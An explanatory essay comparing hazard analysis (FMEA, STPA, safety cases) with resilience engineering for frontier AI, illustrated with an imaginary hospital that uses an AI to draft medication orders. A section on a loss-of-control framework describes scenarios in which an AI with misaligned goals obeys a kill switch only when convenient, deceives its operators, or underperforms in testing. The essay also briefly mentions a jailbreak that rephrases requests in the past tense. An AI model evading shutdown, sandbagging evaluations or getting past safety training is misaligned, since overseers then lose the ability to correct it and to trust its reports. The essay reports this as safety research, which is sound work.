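# Hazard analysis or resilience engineering: which approach to safety fits frontier AI

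## What the disagreement is about, and the terms it uses

Hazard analysis means working out in advance how a system could cause harm, so that its designers can protect against each danger they find. Resilience engineering studies and builds the capacity of organisations and systems to keep working when something unexpected happens. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have argued for decades over how much to rely on each. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face the same argument.

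For a developer, the disagreement is about how to use money and people. A company with a fixed safety budget for the coming year can spend it on protections against dangers it has listed, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, or a test of whether a new model can break into computer networks. It can also pay for things that would help against a danger missing from the list, such as engineers on call with the authority to shut a model down, staff with time to look into odd reports, and a rehearsed way of going back to last month's model. Some purchases do both jobs, but the company still has to decide how to divide its budget.

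A smaller example is an imaginary hospital where an AI model reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders, giving the drug, dose and timing. A pharmacist approves, changes or rejects each draft, and nurses give only what the pharmacist has approved. Researchers already study similar systems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a clinical AI system that supports sepsis treatment in intensive care. One risk discussed there is that the system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

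### Losses, hazards and failure modes

A **loss** is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable. In the hospital, one loss is a patient's death or injury from the wrong medicine, and the managers might add a leak of patient records. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, lets stakeholders choose the losses, which may include a failed mission or a damaged reputation as well as loss of life. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists six losses for a company that uses its own AI models internally to write code, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase.

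A **hazard** is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. A release of radioactive material may kill nobody if the wind blows away from the nearest city. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind or the city, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard, but an aircraft simply being in flight is not, even though it could crash, because flying is its purpose. In the hospital, one hazard is an approved order still in effect for a drug or dose that the patient's condition rules out. Nobody has been harmed at that point, and a nurse may still catch the order or the patient may tolerate the dose.

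A **failure mode** is one way in which a component or step can go wrong. For example, the model might misplace a decimal point, the link to the laboratory might drop so that last night's results never reach the record, or the pharmacist, at the end of a long shift, might approve a draft without reading it. These and many other failures can all cause the same hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners not to confuse failure modes with hazards. They give "brake failure" as an example of a possible cause of a hazard, and say analysts should describe the hazard in a way that holds whatever the cause.

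The distinction matters because a system can enter a hazardous state while all its parts work. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The sensors on the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this of such sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. Although no part had broken, the software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

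Something similar could happen in the hospital. The model drafts a dose that suits the patient's record as it stands at eight in the morning. At nine, a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are clearing drugs slowly. At half past nine, the pharmacist checks the draft against the copy of the record that came with it, finds the dose correct and approves it. The model, the laboratory and the pharmacist have each worked as intended, but the order is wrong. An analyst who asked how each component could fail might well miss this. Starting from the hazard, the analyst would at least have listed the dangerous state, though perhaps not this way of reaching it. A list of hazards therefore covers more than a list of failure modes, but it does not show every way a hazard can arise.

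Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards in AI development, one of which is that a company's safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model it has deployed. This can happen even when every safeguard works as designed, for example if a company puts a stronger model behind safeguards it tuned for a weaker one. This is partly why Carlucci and colleagues chose methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, over Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which catalogues the ways individual components fail.

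Writers define "hazard" differently, and some apparent disagreements are only about words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Under that definition, the pharmacist's careless approval is itself a hazard, so the term no longer distinguishes a dangerous state from the ways into it. Claims about how many hazards an analysis has found mean little unless the reader knows which definition the analyst used.

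An **unlisted hazard** is one that exists but that no analysis of the system has identified. The worry about such hazards is older than modern AI. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment) discusses rare combinations of events that cause accidents even in well-tested and well-analysed systems. Unlisted hazards are hard to argue about because nobody can tell from a list how many hazards it omits. A hospital that goes a year without surprises may have a complete list or may have been lucky.

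### Protections, and the case that they are enough

A **hazard-specific measure** is a protection that designers build against a named hazard or failure mode, which is also their justification for building it. *System safety*, an essay on Nancy Leveson's work, gives an example from nuclear processing. Radioactive materials that come too close together can start an unplanned chain reaction, so designers can store radioactive solutions in containers that cannot get that close to each other. In the hospital, software that refuses an order for penicillin when the record shows a penicillin allergy is also a hazard-specific measure.

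Leveson and Thomas make the justification explicit by numbering each loss, hazard and safety constraint. Each constraint (for example, that aircraft must keep a minimum separation) is labeled with the number of the hazard it prevents, and each hazard with the numbers of the losses it can lead to. A reviewer can then look up what any constraint is for and check whether any constraint guards against a given hazard.

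A **general measure** is a protection meant to work whatever goes wrong, such as the ability to halt, isolate or restore a system. The hospital might keep a switch that stops the AI drafts, and enough staff who can still write orders by hand. The switch would help in a cyberattack, after a faulty update, or in a failure nobody had imagined. Bengio and colleagues say that several practices can mitigate a range of risks, "including some unexpected risks". These practices include continuous monitoring, release to a small group of users first, and several independent layers of defence. General measures do not handle every unexpected risk, however. A switch does nothing about a problem that no one has noticed, and stopping the drafts at a busy hour could delay urgent medicine.

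Hazard-specific measures can include responses as well as prevention. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for the time after a hazard has occurred. If two aircraft come too close, for example, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. This response is hazard-specific because a named hazard justifies it. A single device can also serve as both a hazard-specific and a general measure. The hospital's switch might be included in an analysis to address a known danger and later prove useful against an unknown one. The dispute is over whether a developer should pay for a measure when nobody can name the hazard it addresses.

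A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals instead of prescribing methods, and left operators to show how they had met them. They reasoned that operators knew their plants best and that detailed rules would lag behind a fast-changing industry. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Habli and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge its weaknesses. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and critics point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form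 of regulation.

A safety case argues that a system is safe for a stated use, which is a particular problem for AI because one model can have many uses. The hospital could write a safety case for drafting medication orders under a pharmacist's supervision, but it wouldn't cover the same model's other uses, which may include writing software for a bank and answering schoolchildren's questions. Habli and colleagues observe that recent work on safety cases for frontier AI mostly leaves out the setting and focuses on whether the model has dangerous capabilities and whether its developer can control them.

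### Why frontier AI raises the question

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. In practice people reserve the term for the most capable ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a system general-purpose if it can perform or adapt to a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars as too narrow. A *model* is the program that training produces, and an AI *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a content filter. An *agent* is a system that can plan and act as well as answer, for instance by running commands or changing files on a computer. The hospital's model becomes more like an agent if it can order blood tests on its own.

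Three features of these systems make older safety methods harder to apply. The most basic is that the systems learn their behaviour. A training process adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a model until its outputs improve on a vast number of examples. Programmers do not write rules for cases such as an incomplete patient record. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so an analyst has no specification to check for gaps.

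The uses of a general-purpose model are also open-ended. A pump's makers can specify which liquids it will move and at what pressure, but people can give a model any task, in any wording. Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. In one of their examples, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Aircraft makers cannot test for everything either, so the difference is partly one of degree, but general-purpose models are used in a far wider range of situations.

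Finally, abilities change with each new model. Bengio and colleagues describe the best systems as improving significantly from month to month. If the hospital's supplier swaps in a new model in March, the pharmacist may see the same screen and layout of drafts, while last year's list of hazards describes a system the hospital no longer uses. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones, and that the safety practices now emerging for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management.

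### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky framed a similar choice long before frontier AI models existed. His letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, described "a conflict between anticipation and resilience". He developed the contrast in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), where the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. In his examples, forbidding the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while an inventive drug industry that can produce new treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience.

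Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. His main reason, given in the letter, was that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, and a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to the one that happens. He would have guarded only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealt with the rest as they came. He still wanted some prevention because leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response".

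Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when one knows what will happen, when, how and how much, and then acts on that knowledge. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book (Short, 1990), reduces these conditions to two questions, whether one can predict the change and whether one knows what to do about it. Anticipation is the better choice only when the answer to both is a confident yes. If only one is, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because a preventive step taken with only part of the necessary knowledge may do more harm than good. The hospital's allergy check easily passes both tests, since the danger is familiar and the remedy is to refuse the order. A change in how pharmacists behave after a year of mostly correct drafts would pass neither with any confidence.

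Short accepted that people must sample the unknown in small doses, but thought Wildavsky's general conclusion rested on questionable assumptions. Public health improved at least partly because governments monitored it extensively, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky also added up benefits and harms across a whole society and gave little weight to who bears them, though a patient harmed by a hospital's mistake may not benefit from what the hospital learns. Scale matters too, because a society can learn from the collapse of one firm, while a single hospital or AI company has to survive its own mistakes.

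In a later reply, *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) disputes the idea that resilience is the natural choice for unknown threats. Baum argues that neither risk management nor resilience can prepare people for a completely unknown threat, and that threats are rarely completely unknown. Venetians during the Black Death knew nothing of bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading a disease, and they quarantined incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience. Another of Baum's examples is an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. People could do little to make themselves resilient against it, so lowering the chance of its arrival might achieve more. This extreme case has little bearing on medication orders, but it shows a limit to Wildavsky's argument, because people can learn from an error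 only if they survive it.

The debate over frontier AI now has four main positions. Some safety engineers hold that every protection should trace back to an identified hazard. Resilience engineers, including supporters of what Erik Hollnagel calls Safety-II, which defines safety as many things going right, reply that complex systems fail in ways nobody listed, so safety depends on the capacity to notice and adapt. Others hold that a developer needs both approaches and has to decide how to divide its effort between them. The fourth position is that frontier AI, as companies now build and use it, does not meet the conditions either approach needs to work.

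## The case for tracing every protection to a hazard

Safety engineers who want every protection traced to an identified hazard argue mainly that designers need to know the hazard to design the protection. Suppose the hospital's managers decide to pay for better oversight of the AI drafts. They cannot decide how many people to hire, how fast those people must respond or how to tell whether the oversight works until someone specifies what it should prevent. Say the hazard is an approved order still in effect for a dose that the patient's condition rules out, and the most dangerous drugs can do serious harm within half an hour. Someone must then be able to find and cancel such an order in less than half an hour, day or night. The managers can work out the staffing from that requirement, and can test the oversight by planting a wrong order for an imaginary patient and timing the response.

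Leveson and Thomas take the same step for aircraft. One of their hazards is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. They break it down into narrower hazards, such as braking too weakly after landing. They turn that one into a constraint that the aircraft must slow down within a set number of seconds of landing, at a set rate or faster. They leave the figures blank, but engineers can tell from the constraint which figures they need and what to measure in a test.

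Engineers find it harder to judge whether a protection is adequate when it isn't tied to a hazard. A drill can show that the hospital's switch stops the AI drafts within a minute, but whether a minute is fast enough depends on what has gone wrong. A faster switch is better in any emergency, but speed costs money, and the managers need some danger in mind to decide how much speed to pay for.

On this view, a good safety record cannot replace analysis either. Leveson's *Safety-III*, which defends hazard analysis against Hollnagel's Safety-II, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Operators had used it hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a change over time in how they worked, caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. Nobody could have found the flaw by counting successful treatments.

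Leveson also ranks protections. Engineers should try to eliminate a hazard, make it rarer if they can't, and limit the damage if they can do neither. Her example is the tubing that carries medicine, oxygen and nutrition to patients, which staff can connect wrongly. Incompatible connectors eliminate the hazard but cost more than universal ones. Rules about connecting tubes only make wrong connections rarer. A way to notice and reverse a wrong connection ranks last, although Leveson thinks the safest solution usually includes both prevention and a fallback.

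This ranking favours hazard-specific measures because an engineer can design out a danger only after someone has identified it. A general measure such as a switch mostly helps once something is going wrong, and during concept development there is no running system to monitor or halt. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report which claimed that designers make 70–90% of their safety-related decisions at that stage, and that changing those decisions later may be enormously expensive.

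### What an outsider can check

Traceability, the practice of recording which hazard each protection addresses, matters most to people who did not build the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) describes it as a concept from aerospace and safety-critical software that covers the relationships between a product's requirements, their sources and its design. With the numbering that Leveson and Thomas recommend, a regulator who has never worked in a hospital and knows little about pharmacy can spot a hazard with no constraint.

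The links also help the analysts. If they find a dangerous action that leads to none of the hazards on their list, Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider whether a hazard is missing. When the supplier replaces the AI model, the analysts can follow the links to see which parts of the analysis to redo.

But traceability has limits. An outsider can confirm that the hospital has covered every hazard on its list, but not that the list is complete. Tracing is also harder with AI. Raji and colleagues point out that developers often struggle to determine where a large dataset came from or what a model's weights (the connection strengths set in training) mean, let alone how either relates to a requirement. Developers may never have written the requirements down. In the hospital, an engineer can trace the rule "never exceed the maximum dose" to a line of code in the ordering software, but cannot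 point to the part of the AI model that follows it.

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

FMEA began as a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set it out in seven steps:

1. List what the system has to do, or the steps of a process.
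2. For each item, list the ways it could go wrong, which are the failure modes.
3. Work out the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
5. Identify the controls that could detect the failure and score detection.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.
7. Recommend actions, giving priority to the failure modes with the highest numbers.

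A high detection score usually means that a failure is hard to catch. Rismani and colleagues instead describe 10 as the most likely to be detected, but a team that multiplied by that score would make easily caught failures look more dangerous. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which includes an FMEA of a clinical process with AI support, avoids this confusion by scoring "lack of detectability".

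For the hospital, part of the analysis might look like this, with illustrative scores and a high detectability score meaning hard to catch.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit: the draft gives milligrams instead of micrograms | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Missed allergy: the draft ignores an allergy mentioned only in a doctor's note | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
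| Slow reply: the draft takes several minutes to appear | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The team would start with the wrong-unit error, which causes a thousandfold overdose. If it adds software that rejects any dose outside the drug's normal range, such errors become much easier to catch, so the team lowers the detectability score from 4 to 2 and the risk priority number falls to 54. The missed allergy then becomes the most urgent item. Slow replies happen more often than either of the other failures, but they do little harm and everyone notices them. The method is appealing because each protection has a row in the table that explains what it is for, and the team can estimate how much it will help.

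The weak point is multiplying the scores, because they are only ranks. A 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. A fatal error that almost never happens but would escape every check scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. A moderately harmful error that happens occasionally and sometimes escapes the checks scores 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. The hospital's managers might have good reasons to treat these errors very differently, but both get the same risk priority number.

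The ranks in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* are far from proportional to the quantities they represent. Between the lowest and highest occurrence scores, the frequency of failure rises more than 500-fold, from less than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%. For detectability, the chance of missing the failure rises more than 2,000-fold, from less than one in 10,000 to more than one in five. Multiplying the ranks treats both as tenfold increases.

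Small disagreements about scores can also change the order. If the team had given the wrong unit a 3 for detectability, its number would be 81 and the missed allergy would have come first. Estimates of occurrence can be wrong by much more than one point. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

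These problems affect the ranking of failure modes more than the list itself. A team could ignore the multiplied scores, review every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, and still have a record of what each protection is for. It matters more whether the list contains the right failure modes.

### FMEA for machine learning

In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. They proposed an internal audit with FMEA as a central part. Auditors begin the FMEA while working out who built the system and how, use it to decide what to test, and update it with the results. One of their invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The stakes are low, but the analysis shows that the booth would work less well for some people with autism and for people whose cultures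 have different norms about smiling, a failure mode the designers might have overlooked.

*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) applies failure mode and effects analysis to fairness. A company assesses failure modes separately, rather than giving the whole AI system one level of risk, and identifies the groups of users involved. It then considers fairness when judging how likely and severe each failure is.

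Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022 about using FMEA and STPA to manage social and ethical risks. Most of the interviews lasted about an hour, so the results are first impressions, not evidence that the methods work. Participants liked the structure and could readily name failure modes, but doubted they could name them all. They also had trouble with the first step of FMEA, listing functions, because a large model has no parts comparable to a bicycle's tyre or brake. One research scientist said of such models that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Rismani and colleagues then applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models in a case study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023).

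Engineers are still extending FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a version called AI-FMEA, which links failure modes to their causes, to signals an operator could observe and to controls. It adds failures of planning and action for agents, and failures of communication and harmful group behaviour for systems of several agents. Some engineers also use language models to help write the analysis. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such work, reports that the models speed up drafting and can suggest new failure modes, but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

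Leveson thinks this effort is misplaced. She writes that other industries are phasing FMEA out because it cannot handle complex systems, and she is surprised that healthcare is now taking it up. She gives no figures, and she has a stake in the matter because she developed STPA. Continuing work on AI-FMEA suggests that the method is not being phased out everywhere, but her technical objection does not depend on how many companies still use it.

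The objection is that FMEA relies on taking a system apart. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and an analyst must be able to understand the interactions by looking at two components at a time. The hospital does not meet most of these conditions. How carefully the pharmacist reads a draft depends partly on how good the previous thousand drafts were, so a more accurate model may make the pharmacist less careful. An analyst who scored the model and the pharmacist separately, and assumed the pharmacist would keep catching the same share of errors, would overestimate the safety of the whole system.

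*An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier guide with an opening chapter by Leveson, uses the term "component interaction accidents" for cases like the Mars Polar Lander, where no part had broken. Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would have covered the ways it could break, but the device was working on the ferries.

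### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Analysts using STPA treat safety as a problem of control. They look for ways the people and machines controlling a process could fail to keep it within safe limits, even if nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps.

The analysts begin with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, and adding detail later. For the hospital, the loss is a patient's death or injury. H-1 is an approved order that the patient's condition rules out, and H-2 is a patient going without an urgently needed medicine. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, so H-1 becomes the rule that no approved order may be in effect if the patient's condition rules it out.

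**Control structure.** Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback. In the hospital, managers set rules and staffing for the pharmacists, pharmacists approve orders for the nurses to carry out, and nurses treat the patient. Blood test results and nurses' observations travel back up. The AI model sends drafts to the pharmacist but has no authority over orders. People may not always obey the commands in the diagram, and the feedback may not always arrive, so later steps examine how both can go wrong.

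Each controller in the diagram has what Leveson and Thomas call a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. The pharmacist's process model includes the belief that the patient's kidneys are working normally. Such beliefs need feedback to stay accurate, and sometimes the diagram alone shows that a controller lacks it. Here, the pharmacist decides using a copy of the record made when the AI model wrote the draft, and no arrow in the diagram carries later blood test results to the pharmacist.

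**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then look for situations in which each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take it | The pharmacist does not approve an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis [H-2] |
| Someone takes it | The pharmacist approves a dose too high for the patient's present kidney function [H-1] |
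| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pharmacist approves an urgent medicine hours after the patient needed it [H-2] |
| Someone stops it too soon or continues it too long | A nurse continues a drip of a blood-pressure drug after the patient's pressure has become too high [H-1] |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but the claim covers only the kinds of unsafe action, not the situations that make an action unsafe. The categories ensure that an analyst considers whether approving an order could be dangerous, but the analyst still has to think of kidney function. They also want the analyst to describe the true situation rather than the controller's belief about it. The analyst should therefore write "approves the dose when the kidneys are clearing drugs slowly" and explain the pharmacist's mistake later.

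**Loss scenarios.** In the last step, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to explain why it might happen. A controller may break down, follow bad rules, receive a harmful instruction from another controller or have a false picture of the process. The analysts also consider safe commands that nobody carries out properly, for example when a pharmacist cancels an order but the nurse's list does not change.

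Working backwards leads the analysts to the outdated record. They ask why a competent pharmacist would approve a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. One answer is missing feedback. Every component worked, but the new blood test never reached the pharmacist. The FMEA team above listed ways the draft could be wrong, but this draft was right when the model wrote it. A careful FMEA team might have listed "record changes before approval" as a failure mode of the approval step, but the method would not have prompted it to. STPA requires analysts to consider late and missing feedback for every unsafe action.

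To prevent this scenario, the ordering software could refuse an approval if a new result has arrived since the model wrote the draft. The hospital could test this protection by sending a result after the draft is written and before it is approved. The protection traces back through the scenario and the unsafe action to H-1, and from there to a patient's death or injury.

Leveson describes a real case of this kind. A nurse did not give a patient a required medicine before surgery. The operation was new to the hospital, and earlier operations had not needed the medicine. Nobody had told the nurse about the change, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible. Everyone thought someone else was giving the medicine. Investigators using Leveson's approach identified these causes, but only after the same thing had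 happened three times. The case is good evidence that such accidents occur and that blaming the nurse would have fixed little, but it does not show that an analyst would have predicted the problem before the first operation. Leveson and Thomas claim, however, that STPA has found more causes than older methods in every comparison, including causes of accidents the analysts had not heard about.

### Constraints that hold whatever the cause

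Critics of hazard analysis say that no list is ever complete. Its supporters' best reply is that the list may not need to be, because an STPA constraint applies to a state of the system, however that state is reached. *System safety engineering*, a review of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, gives an example from the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where the constraint was that methyl isocyanate must never touch water. That constraint is the same whether the water comes from a leaking valve, a cleaning hose or a saboteur.

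A protection can work in the same way. Suppose that just before a nurse gives a drug, the hospital's software checks the drug and dose against the patient's latest test results and allergies, and blocks anything the patient's condition rules out. This check would catch a wrong unit, an approval based on an outdated record, an order altered by a hacker and many errors that nobody had imagined. It is hazard-specific because H-1 justifies it, but it also protects against causes missing from the analysis. Some of the surprises that resilience engineers worry about are new causes of a familiar hazard, and a constraint on the hazard can protect against those.

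The reply works better for the constraint than for the equipment that enforces it. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft software that stops pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous. When a Tupolev aircraft landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so reverse thrust stayed off. The pilots, who expected it to work, applied high engine power to stop faster, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. The software had enforced the constraint against reverse thrust in the air, but it failed to detect the landing. In the same way, the hospital's check will pass a wrong dose if the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples. Analysts can look for such problems in the last step of STPA, but then they are listing causes again, and that list may be incomplete too.

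STPA also depends on someone naming the loss. Suppose that after three years of reliable drafts, the hospital's younger pharmacists can no longer work out a difficult dose on their own. If the managers listed only injured patients and leaked records as losses, the analysts have no reason to treat this as a problem in itself. The choice of losses depends on who takes part. An AI ethicist interviewed by Rismani and colleagues spoke of "inherent blind spots" in a team that could not represent a global perspective. STPA gives such a team a disciplined way to protect what it values, but it cannot add concerns that no one on the team has.

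The boundary of the system raises a similar problem. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction conceived by the analyst, and advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. The hospital would therefore leave out how the supplier trains the model, and the supplier would leave out how the hospital's pharmacists work. Suppose the supplier makes the model's explanations more fluent, and pharmacists start to check the drafts less carefully. Each organisation controls only part of that sequence, so both analyses could miss it. The problem is worse for the developer of a general-purpose model, who has thousands of such customers. People interviewed by Rismani and colleagues questioned how either method would work for a system with no defined application or with many, such as a large language model.

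### A framework for AI loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to organise the ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) Their framework classifies causes and is meant to help analysts in the last step of an STPA study, when they are looking for loss scenarios. The table at its centre covers a simple arrangement in which people oversee a process that contains an AI. Each row describes one way to lose control and records:

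- the phase of the system's life, such as development or operation
- the hazard
- the control action involved, such as using a kill switch
- whether the control action is itself unsafe (type A) or is sound but not properly carried out (type B)
- the more specific form of the problem, such as an action not taken or continued for the wrong length of time
- the causal factor, such as a controller's false picture of the process
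- a description of the scenario
- the characteristic of AI that lies behind it, such as deception or situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances)

In one row, the control action is the kill switch. The AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. The operators do not know this, so they leave the system running. Barrett and colleagues classify the cause as a failure of the controller's process model, and list the AI's misaligned goals, agency and situational awareness as the underlying characteristics.

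Many of the other scenarios concern people and institutions. An organisation may recognise that it should take an AI system offline but depend on it too heavily to do so. A government may relax its rules after a few years in which it avoided accidents only by luck. Operators may underestimate a model that performed below its real ability in testing.

The table can be read in either direction. Someone responsible for a particular system starts from the hazard and uses the rows as prompts to work back to possible causes. Someone working on regulation can start from a characteristic such as deception and see what it might lead to, which helps them choose what to prevent.

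Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat messages for bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. In one scenario, an operator adds a keyword to the agent's instructions, and the change interacts unpredictably with what the agent has learned, making it less accurate overall. In another, the agent discovers patterns that predict bomb plots better than the terms its operators chose, and starts using those instead. The operators' understanding of the system is then out of date, even if the agent is working well.

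The authors found the framework straightforward to apply, and many rows of the table fitted the case. This is weak evidence, since they designed both the framework and the example and did not compare the results with another method's. They also mention that Simon Mylius separately applied STPA to an AI coding agent. They describe their table as preliminary. It covers only the operation of a system and leaves out groups of interacting agents and AI systems that modify themselves. They add that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis method, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

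In every complete row of the framework's table, the hazard column contains the same placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", and users have to fill in X themselves. The framework therefore gives analysts more causes to consider for hazards they have already named. An AI company that has not thought of a particular loss, or has drawn its boundary too narrowly, will not find the missing hazard in the table.

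## The case for building capacity to handle surprise

Resilience engineers would still have the hospital block orders that involve known allergies or outdated approvals. They would also have it invest in the capacity to handle surprise, and their argument for this starts with why ordinary work usually succeeds.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named two views of safety Safety-I and Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out both for healthcare. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Managers look for what failed or might cause harm, then remove it or put a barrier in its way. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, so managers also study how people do their work on an ordinary day.

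Hollnagel and colleagues think Safety-I relies on two assumptions that fit machines better than organisations. One is that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart. This works for a CT scanner, which engineers built from parts, but not for a hospital divided into departments, roles and tasks. Both sides agree on this limit, which is also the basis of Leveson's objection to FMEA.

The other assumption is that each component either works or has failed, as a light bulb does. A pharmacist's work varies by degrees and never switches from working to failed. The pharmacist may spend five minutes on an order for a transplant patient and ten seconds on a repeat order for paracetamol, and may check more carefully in the morning than at the end of a shift.

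This variation is necessary because nobody can write instructions detailed enough for every case. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish *work as imagined* (what managers and designers believe happens) from *work as done* (what actually happens). One of their examples is a clinical guideline on headache or asthma that runs to fifty pages or more. Emergency doctors who read and applied all of it for each patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems also have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. Staff cope by working out which parts matter for each patient.

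The hospital pharmacist compares drafts with the full record for dangerous drugs and frail patients and skims the rest, though managers may imagine that every draft gets the full check. On most days skimming helps patients because urgent medicines arrive on time, but one day the pharmacist skims a draft that needed a full check. This illustrates the central claim of Safety-II, that success and failure both come from people adjusting their work to the conditions. If the managers banned skimming, they would prevent some errors but delay many urgent medicines.

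An investigator may find no broken part and no single cause. Hollnagel and colleagues call an outcome *emergent* if nobody can explain it by examining the system's parts separately. It might come from temporary conditions that are gone by the time anyone investigates, such as a nurse having a headache on a day when two departments were arguing over resources. A hospital cannot remove those conditions, but it may be able to change the circumstances that produced them if it knows how the work is normally done.

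Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate how little attention ordinary work gets by imagining a process that fails once in 10,000 times. Regulators require reports on the failure and specialists study it, but almost nobody looks at the 9,999 successes. (They add that failures in hospitals are far more common, affecting between a few percent and 10% of inpatients, depending on how one counts.) Successes are informative if they involve the same shortcuts and last-minute corrections as the failures. Otherwise they may not be, however many there are, just as thousands of normal landings may reveal nothing about a crack in a wing. Hollnagel and colleagues believe successes and failures usually do involve the same shortcuts and corrections, because an activity that goes wrong has usually gone right many times before.

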